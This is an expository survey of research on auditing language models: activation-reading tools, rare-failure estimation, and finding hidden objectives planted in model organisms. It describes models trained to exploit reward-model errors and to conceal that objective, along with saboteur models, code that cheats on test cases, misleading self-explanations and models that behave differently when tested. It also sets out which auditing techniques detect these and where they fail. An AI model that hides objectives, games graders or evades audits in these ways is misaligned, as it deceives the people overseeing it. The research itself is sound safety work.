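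An investigation costs about two dollars. In one, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma's answers were evidently based on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic. This causal explanation is well supported, and finding it didn't require examining the model's activations.

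Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results to build claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The wide gap makes sense because, with 30 answers on each side, chance alone can easily move a rate by 10 points. The false claims are still plausible, since each comes from a hypothesis that the agent chose to test.

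### No gain from three activation-reading tools

Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and had it estimate the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labeled features. They scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that Opus rates a random true claim above a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with the oracle, 0.808 with the natural language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder.

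The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the model under study or when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA, falling from 0.793 to 0.654. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but neither change produced a gain.

The tools changed Opus's predictions, sometimes for the better. In an early run, an NLA revealed that Gemma had memorized a false explanation of a piece of code, and Opus corrected its prediction. In another, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. Changing the default eliminated the behavior. From the transcript alone, Opus gave a 56 percent chance that it would. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and after reading the NLA's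 descriptions, which were full of famous streamers, Opus lowered its estimate to 32 percent. Across all the claims, the NLA mostly pushed Opus toward predicting that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 percent and raised it on false ones from 74 to 81 percent.

The NLA's descriptions seldom stated explicitly that the edited feature caused the behavior, which was the information Opus needed. In a sample of 479 true claims, they did so for only three, or 0.6 percent. Checking the descriptions of every token, rather than only those Opus had selected, raised this to just 1.2 percent. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but the transcript also mentioned both.

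The experiment tested only read-only tools. Opus could not edit the prompt, since that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, or change activations, which comes close to the same thing. The result therefore isn't evidence against steering, patching, or attribution graphs that researchers check by intervening. It also doesn't show how well a perfect tool would do, because some of the claims may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

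The test also favors reading the transcript, since every cause tested is something in the prompt that an agent could find and edit. Activation-reading tools might do better when the cause isn't in the text, such as an unstated suspicion that the conversation is a test. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't find the tools' failure on simple, checkable causes encouraging. They recommend treating causal claims based on such tools, which Anthropic uses in the safety reports it publishes with new models, as only suggestive. That seems right, since the failure on checkable causes leaves little reason to trust the tools on causes that people can't check.

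People often defend the tools as a way to generate hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviors that Anthropic had explained with the help of NLAs, described each one to two older Opus models, and asked for five guesses at its cause. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten tries. For the answer 491, it was the first guess every time. So the NLA wasn't needed to generate that hypothesis, although the attribution graph still provided evidence for it.

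CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. After training on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, Qwen3-8B predicted which new edits would matter nearly as well as Opus 4.8. But in a matched comparison, Llama 3.1 8B did equally well after training on the same claims about Qwen. The improvement therefore apparently came from the record of Qwen's behavior rather than from any special access Qwen has to its own internal states.

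### When a model won't explain itself

A model may also state the rule behind its behavior, correctly or incorrectly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) varied this deliberately. It trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, each by its own planted rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car, such as its brand, price and condition, and decides whether to buy it. The rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. For example, a tree that uses price and condition might accept new cars below one price and used cars below another.

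A third of the models learned to follow each answer with the true reason. Another third learned to give a confident reason based on a different rule that used none of the same facts. The rest learned to give only the answer. GPT-5.1 then received ten random inputs with a model's answers. In some runs, it also received one tool's output for those inputs. It wrote its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied this guess to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage GPT-4.1 got right, with margins of error of about 2 points either way. Random guessing would score about 50.

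| Added to the ten answers | No explanations | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Gradient attribution (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading their explanations worked at least as well as any white-box method. When the explanations were missing or misleading, only gradient attribution helped consistently, by about 3 to 5 points. Gradient attribution measures how much a small change in each part of the input shifts the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and RelP is a refined version of it. Circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

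Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the tools' scores depended on whether a fact belonged to the planted rule. This explained an extra 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2 percent in the sparse autoencoder and other non-gradient scores they examined. Some of those scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. For example, they showed that the model had registered the price, but not whether the price affected the decision. This matches what Karvonen and colleagues found in the NLA's descriptions.

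The poor result for circuit tracing is tentative. The traces were so long that the researchers filtered them and cut them to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's input, which may have removed useful information. They also didn't follow up the traces with interventions. But anyone who audits a model with circuit tracing has to deal with the same amount of output.

The gain from gradient attribution is also less impressive than it looks. A simple program with no white-box access, which generated random decision trees and let those that fitted the ten answers vote, scored 77.1 percent without explanations and 78.5 percent with misleading ones. Knowing what kind of rule to look for, which nobody knows for a real model, helped nearly as much as white-box access. RelP's advantage was largest when data was scarce, at about 10 points with only three observed answers. No method scored above 61 percent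 on rules that used four facts. A coding agent then spent about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve on these methods, and beat RelP by only 1 or 2 points.

### A limit on what any tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions:

gain ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the tool's output, minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor without it. I is a conditional mutual information:

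I = I(Y; W | D, V, X)

X is a new input, Y is the model's answer to it, D is the set of answers already observed, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. I is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from seeing W, for someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

If I is 0.01 nats, the limit is √0.005, or about 0.071, so the tool can add at most about 7 percentage points to accuracy. A tool can nearly reach this limit. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely without the tool, and that its output always shifts the probability of "yes" to either 57 or 43 percent. I is then about 0.0098 nats, and accuracy rises from 50 to 57 percent.

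The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. A tool can therefore raise the predictor's accuracy by at most the average shift it causes in the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this shift to the square root of half the information gained. Averaging over all cases gives the formula.

If the model truthfully states its rule, V already determines Y, so I is close to zero and no tool can add much. But this limit applies to ideal predictors. GPT-5.1 isn't one, so a tool that adds no information could still help it by making a pattern easier to see.

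### Auditing with queries alone

The ten answers in *Pando* were chosen at random. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) found that an auditor can do much better by choosing its own queries. They used data from a large stroke trial to train eight small statistical models and neural networks, not language models, to predict patients' outcomes from 25 facts, such as age and blood pressure. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some treated a known risk factor as protective, and others had an abrupt jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

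GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could write code and request predictions for any patient it made up, but could not see inside the model. It had to produce a list of problems and a formula that imitates the model. On patients from later in the trial, its formulas explained an average of 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9 percent for formulas fitted by an analyst. Astra's formulas were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. Such a formula describes the model's behavior and predicts it very well, but is too long for a doctor to grasp quickly.

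GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and nearly always listed it first. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed risk factor. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60 percent of those failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but about 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

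They also repeated the audits of the two unflawed neural networks with the weights available. The formulas then explained 95.1 percent of the variation, compared with 94.7 percent through queries alone, so access to the weights added almost nothing to the overall description. Since neither network had a planted flaw, this doesn't test whether weights help to find one.

Queries work so well here partly because the task is easy to explore. There are only 25 inputs, the auditor can change one at a time, and each query returns an exact score. The prompt also listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and the planted subgroups each covered 6 to 13 percent of patients. By contrast, a language model accepts any text, and a serious flaw may show up in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations.

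### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the model fails with probability p on each test, the probability that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. A service that handles a million similar conversations a day could then have 300 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

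Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone notices each failure. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 prompts aren't independent tests of everything users might ask, and the calculation fails completely if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses "low probability estimation" to mean estimating, more efficiently than sampling does, how often a model's output has some precisely defined property when inputs come from a given distribution. If the true probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no examples, so they can't distinguish one in 10 billion from one in 100 quintillion.

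### Getting more out of samples

Testers can improve on plain sampling by breaking a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose 1 in 100 answers starts in a suspicious way, and 1 in 100 of those ends in a failure, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. A thousand ordinary answers would probably contain no failure. But a tester could start a thousand answers, find about ten suspicious openings and continue each 100 times. About ten of these thousand continuations would fail, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000.

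*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by periodically shifting samples toward the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's activations. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling, for both small and large modern models. The method needs white-box access but no explanation of the activations, which only have to indicate where to sample more. It would presumably help little with a failure that gives no sign until the last moment.

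Other methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs to rare ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, when the true probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs with this effect often found none and so estimated the probability as zero.

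An earlier method called quadratic logit decomposition avoids this by working with activations. It splits the activation from each ordinary input into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand inputs yield a million artificial activations, some of which make the target token the top choice. The method treats the two parts as independent, which is not quite true, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's own method fits a distribution to the activations and approaches the rare event in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it was more accurate on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. Because the older method tends to overestimate, it could score better when underestimates counted much more, which may be the right weighting for catastrophic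 failures.

All such extrapolation assumes that the activations behind a failure resemble more extreme versions of ordinary ones. If the failure comes from a separate mechanism that ordinary inputs never trigger, ordinary activations may contain no trace of it.

### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to predict how models will act without assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher from June 2026, says that never making this assumption is the rule that guides the work. ARC wants to use a model's weights and a description of its inputs to calculate how often the model would fail, even if nobody has ever seen it fail.

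A simple case shows why this could work. A number drawn from the standard bell curve exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. Ten thousand draws would almost certainly not include one, but the formula for the curve gives the probability directly.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this to simple neural networks whose inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running any input through the network. It describes each distribution by its averages, how pairs of activations vary together, and further terms called cumulants, which capture departures from a bell curve. They prove that, for a network of width n, the best version reaches a given accuracy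 about n times faster than sampling, provided the required accuracy is high enough.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeds a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of width 256. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000.

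However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. Training gives the weights structure that the method ignores, and Wu and colleagues think that accounting for this structure will probably require a record of the training. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to detect structure as training adds it to the weights, use it to better estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless, which is one reason to watch the training. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't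 yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and it has spent little time on realistic inputs. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

Success might produce good predictions without the human understanding that people often also want from a mechanistic account. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because it would be used by an algorithm. The proofs by Gross and colleagues about small trained networks did draw on human understanding, but their guarantees were much too loose for rare failures.

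ARC also opened the problem to the public through a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write programs that predict each neuron's average activation from a network's weights, and try to be more accurate than sampling with a similar amount of computation. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The second phase, with a deadline of October 17, 2026, used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The lower ratio of depth to width should favor methods like ARC's, whose error Wu and colleagues expect to depend on that ratio. The contest still uses untrained networks, and AIcrowd calls doing the same for trained ones the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

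## Searching for hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that guides a model's behavior across many situations and that the model doesn't disclose when asked. To say that a model has one is to claim that it tends to do whatever it represents as serving the goal, even in situations its training never covered. The model need not want anything in the human sense. A single goal can cause many different failures, so someone who knows the goal may be able to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Developers look for hidden objectives in alignment audits, which are systematic investigations of a model, usually done before its release.

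A list of odd behaviors isn't enough to identify an objective. Suppose a model adds chocolate to savory recipes, recommends films to people who asked about something else, and avoids suggesting that anyone see a doctor. It may have picked up three unrelated habits from bad training data. It may be trying to please users and misjudging what they like. Or it may be trying to score well with an automated grader that it believes rewards all three. Bayes' rule shows why the list can't decide between, say, the grader and the habits:

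P(goal | list) ÷ P(habits | list) = [P(goal) ÷ P(habits)] × [P(list | goal) ÷ P(list | habits)]

If the goal and the habits predict the list equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Only a behavior that is more likely under one explanation than the other can change the odds. Suppose a model seeking high grades would exploit any given quirk of the grader 60 percent of the time, while a model with only habits would do so 10 percent of the time. If the model exploits three new quirks, and the three results are independent, the odds in favor of the goal rise by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. But an auditor has to think of the goal before choosing a test like this.

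### A model that plays to its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game in which investigators try to find a flaw planted in a model without knowing what it is. The flaw concerned reward models. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

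Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such errors, for example that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about the errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors left out of this second stage. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, because the only thing connecting the 52 behaviors is the belief that reward models favor them. To guard against the possibility that the model was imitating whatever it had read about in the documents, the researchers also tested it on new errors that they introduced only at test time.

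At first the model's responses readily revealed its objective of getting high scores, so the researchers hid the objective by training the model not to reveal it.

### Four teams

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. All but one could search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

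Three teams gave the correct answer, and the team without the training data failed. The successful teams chatted with the model and cataloged its quirks. They asked it to rate its own traits, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They also supplied the opening words of a supposedly private note, which the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. The decisive evidence was the small part of the training data that described the errors. Once the teams found it, they could read the full list or ask the model to tell them everything it could about the subject.

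The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes to find the model's hidden objective. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active sparse autoencoder features until it found one that responds to text about reward model errors. This at first astonished Anthropic's researchers, because the result seemed to expose something the model had learned not to mention. They then tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. It found the crucial documents just as well without using the model's internals.

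The omelette example makes a better case for examining the model's internals. Searching the training data with the chocolate omelette recipe will turn up other recipes and nothing suspicious. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward model errors, and the researchers showed, by switching these features on and off, that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This links a behavior to an idea that appears nowhere in the prompt or the answer. However, the researchers did this after the game, when they already knew which features would point to the hidden objective.

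Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and points out that real training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything.

### Replaying the game

Anthropic also compared eight auditing techniques outside the game. One has the model write both sides of a conversation. The training against confession covered only the model's replies as the assistant, and when writing as the user it sometimes asked directly about the hidden objective. The technique revealed something about reward model errors in only 1.2 percent of samples. Another technique, in which the model continues a third-person account of an assistant's strange behavior, did so in 11.4 percent.

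Even these rates may depend on gaps in one model's training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the flaw in Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained the model not to confess, both techniques revealed almost nothing. They then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama, without the made-up documents. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models. This is what one would expect if the quirks had a common cause. But the feature also responds to chemistry and technology, and the researchers did not switch it off to see whether the quirks would stop. They also don't know whether an auditor who hadn't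 been told the answer would have noticed it.

People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the original model to agents built from language models, which can start afresh each time. A single agent solved the game in 13 percent of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Semantic search and interpretability tools were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that those agents failed when their autoencoder was trained on data that didn't include the made-up documents.

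### Fifty-six targets

Testing tools on one flawed model can't show which ones work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or getting much peppier as a conversation goes on. Half of the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. For each behavior and method, the researchers trained one model weakly against confessing and another more strongly. The models with the stronger training confessed in only 1 or 2 percent of tests.

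The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each target model.

Three of the tools get unusual text out of a model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

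| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

The best tools were therefore all black-box. Five configurations used white-box access: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token scores as if they came from the last layer. They helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, they averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. For models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same weaker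 training, the difference was about one point. With the stronger training, the white-box tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat alone.

The black-box tools also had limits. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents, presumably because such models readily continue that kind of text. But on the hardest group of models, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

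How well each tool worked depended on the behavior. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest version of this model, chat alone exposed the behavior in 1 of 16 runs. Autoencoder features about AI governance raised this to 8, activation oracles to 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools to 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. But when that model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

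Most of AuditBench's 14 behaviors are symptoms rather than objectives. An agent succeeds if it reports that "this model flatters the user", whether or not it can explain why. A few, such as secretly wanting users to become attached, are closer to goals, but the agent still only has to describe the goal, not show that the goal produces the behavior.

### Evidence the agents didn't use

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent. They give three explanations.

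In two thirds of runs, agents given text completion without scaffolding never used it, even though it was useful. With prefilling, they tended to start the model's response with words it would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it took these choices away from the agent.

Misleading output also drew agents away from work that would have succeeded. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many probes as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their probes to check suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri's summaries found that the target deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found its concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared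 with 60 for chat alone.

The third obstacle is that thinking of a correct hypothesis is much harder than recognizing it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The autoencoder produced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the cheating, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. They also missed the correct hypothesis when they had black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described the model that grew peppier, but the agents read this as sycophancy.

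Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and a better investigator would probably use all these tools better. But the agent's ability doesn't explain the whole gap. Activation-reading tools also gave no gain when Karvonen and colleagues tested much stronger models on behaviors that nobody had planted.

### Comparing a target with its original

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tries a white-box and a black-box way of doing this on AuditBench. The white-box method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which leaves a table of differences, ΔW. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes any such table as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

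ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and each σ gives the strength of the pattern. The method keeps only the first and strongest term, on the theory that the planted behavior is concentrated there and the side effects are spread over the rest. It did substantially better than the best earlier methods on models that had learned from documents, but no better than the baseline on models that had learned from demonstrations.

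The black-box method, called adversarial decoding, compares the two models' token scores during generation and exaggerates the differences, so that tokens that fine-tuning made only slightly more likely appear in the text. It matched the white-box method without needing weights or activations. Outside auditors often have no earlier version of the model to compare, but the method also works if they compare the target with a model instructed to be safe.

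Neither method traces how the changed weights produce the behavior, and neither does a third approach. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes 3 to 25 percent of a model's parameters toward some behavior, which brings the behavior out more strongly in a model that already has it. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, but the difference disappeared when too many parameters could change. The auditor has to choose the behavior to train toward, so the method can only test for behaviors the auditor already suspects.

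### Naming the cause without the data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues again audited the model that produces what its grader rewards, this time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. They trained the NLA on ordinary text without any of the made-up documents, and in some runs the agent had no training data to search. To win, the agent had to show that the model had learned about reward model errors as a documented phenomenon.

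Agents with the NLA could do this without the data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of its activations and found the behavior labeled as a case of "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text didn't help. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

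However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. A description of the cause, such as "it exploits what it believes are reward models' errors", doesn't specify which errors the model believes in. To predict that the model would put chocolate in an omelette, an agent needs to know both the model's goal and its belief about chocolate. The teams in the original game found all 52 behaviors because the documents that revealed the cause also listed the beliefs. An agent without those documents could identify the cause and still have to discover each behavior by trying prompts.

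With a list of symptoms, users know what to expect and a developer can test whether a repair worked. But a developer who had only the list might train the model to stop adding chocolate while leaving it just as ready to exploit the next error it learned about.

Two details make the success less impressive. First, the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward model errors. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific quirks but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained knowledge from the made-up documents. When it wrote about reward model errors, the idea may have come from the activation, or an activation about an odd recipe may have triggered knowledge stored in the NLA's weights. Fraser-Taliente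 and colleagues think that training the NLA brought out knowledge latent in the target. The information would help an auditor either way, but it shows that the target was using the idea when it wrote the recipe only if the idea came from the activation.

Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training found the made-up documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. Unexpectedly, agents with all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and searched mainly there. The NLA did help these agents.

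None of these audits found the objective by tracing a mechanism. The winning teams found documents, the AuditBench agents mostly found behaviors, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions a black box. The closest any audit came to a mechanism was when Anthropic's researchers switched features on and off during the omelette recipe. This experiment showed that one internal state contributed to one behavior, but not how the request for an omelette produced that state or how that state led to chocolate in the recipe. An auditor can evidently discover an objective without a mechanistic account. Such an account would be more useful afterward, for checking that the suspected objective really produces the behavior.

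### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these results come from flaws that researchers planted. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and some certainly are. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine three models that were trying to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, without knowing which were which. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

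Whether a tool finds a planted flaw can depend as much on how researchers planted it as on what the flaw is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. White-box tools still gave very different results across the methods. An activation oracle led to the right answer 41.1 percent of the time on average, but only 10.8 percent of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise than adding it afterward. The method that made one quirk easiest to detect was often not the easiest for another, so a tool's score on one set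 of planted flaws is a poor guide to its score on the next.

Researchers have tried to make planted flaws more realistic by mixing unrelated examples into the training. According to Kocher and colleagues, this weakens a method that looks for the flaw in the differences between two models' activations. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the flaw harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. Their tools also worked best when they could compare a model with its original, but many real models have no obvious original.

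A planted flaw can be easier to find when it is more realistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that many planted flaws come with unintended damage to the model. They examined 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando* and found that the models' written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. When they retrained these models more gently, the logit lens improved most on the ones whose general abilities recovered most. Among models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. A tool can therefore fail on a planted flaw because the planting damaged the model, and the test would then make the tool look worse than it is.

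In at least one natural case, reading activations led to a cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English, often before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples in the data. As with the original game, the confirmation came from the training data. However, this was a fault rather than an objective, and the model did not try to hide it.

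Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted a flaw that a medical model might plausibly acquire by itself. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that a patient's sex, age or race biased their answers to medical questions, for example by choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's biased answers and could question the model further and use white-box tools. The agent did best on race and worst on age. All three white-box tools helped with race, but one of them, steering toward honesty, made the agent do worse on age.

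Across 163 of these models, black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated the bias in its chain of thought. Part of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases rather than between models with the same bias. Still, it suggests that an agent with black-box access succeeded largely because the models wrote down what was influencing them. Wang, Bau and Wallace had trained the models only on which answer to choose, so the training did not discourage the models from mentioning the patient's race or age in their reasoning. If a model had learned not to mention these, such an agent would have much less evidence to use.

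## Telling deception from error

A model whose answers depend on a patient's race, but whose explanations never mention it, is misleading its users, though it may not be deceiving them. An output is deceptive if it is false or misleading, the model internally represents it as false or misleading, and it serves to mislead someone. An error fails the second condition because the model doesn't represent the output as false or misleading. A villain's lie in a story fails the third because it doesn't serve to mislead the reader.

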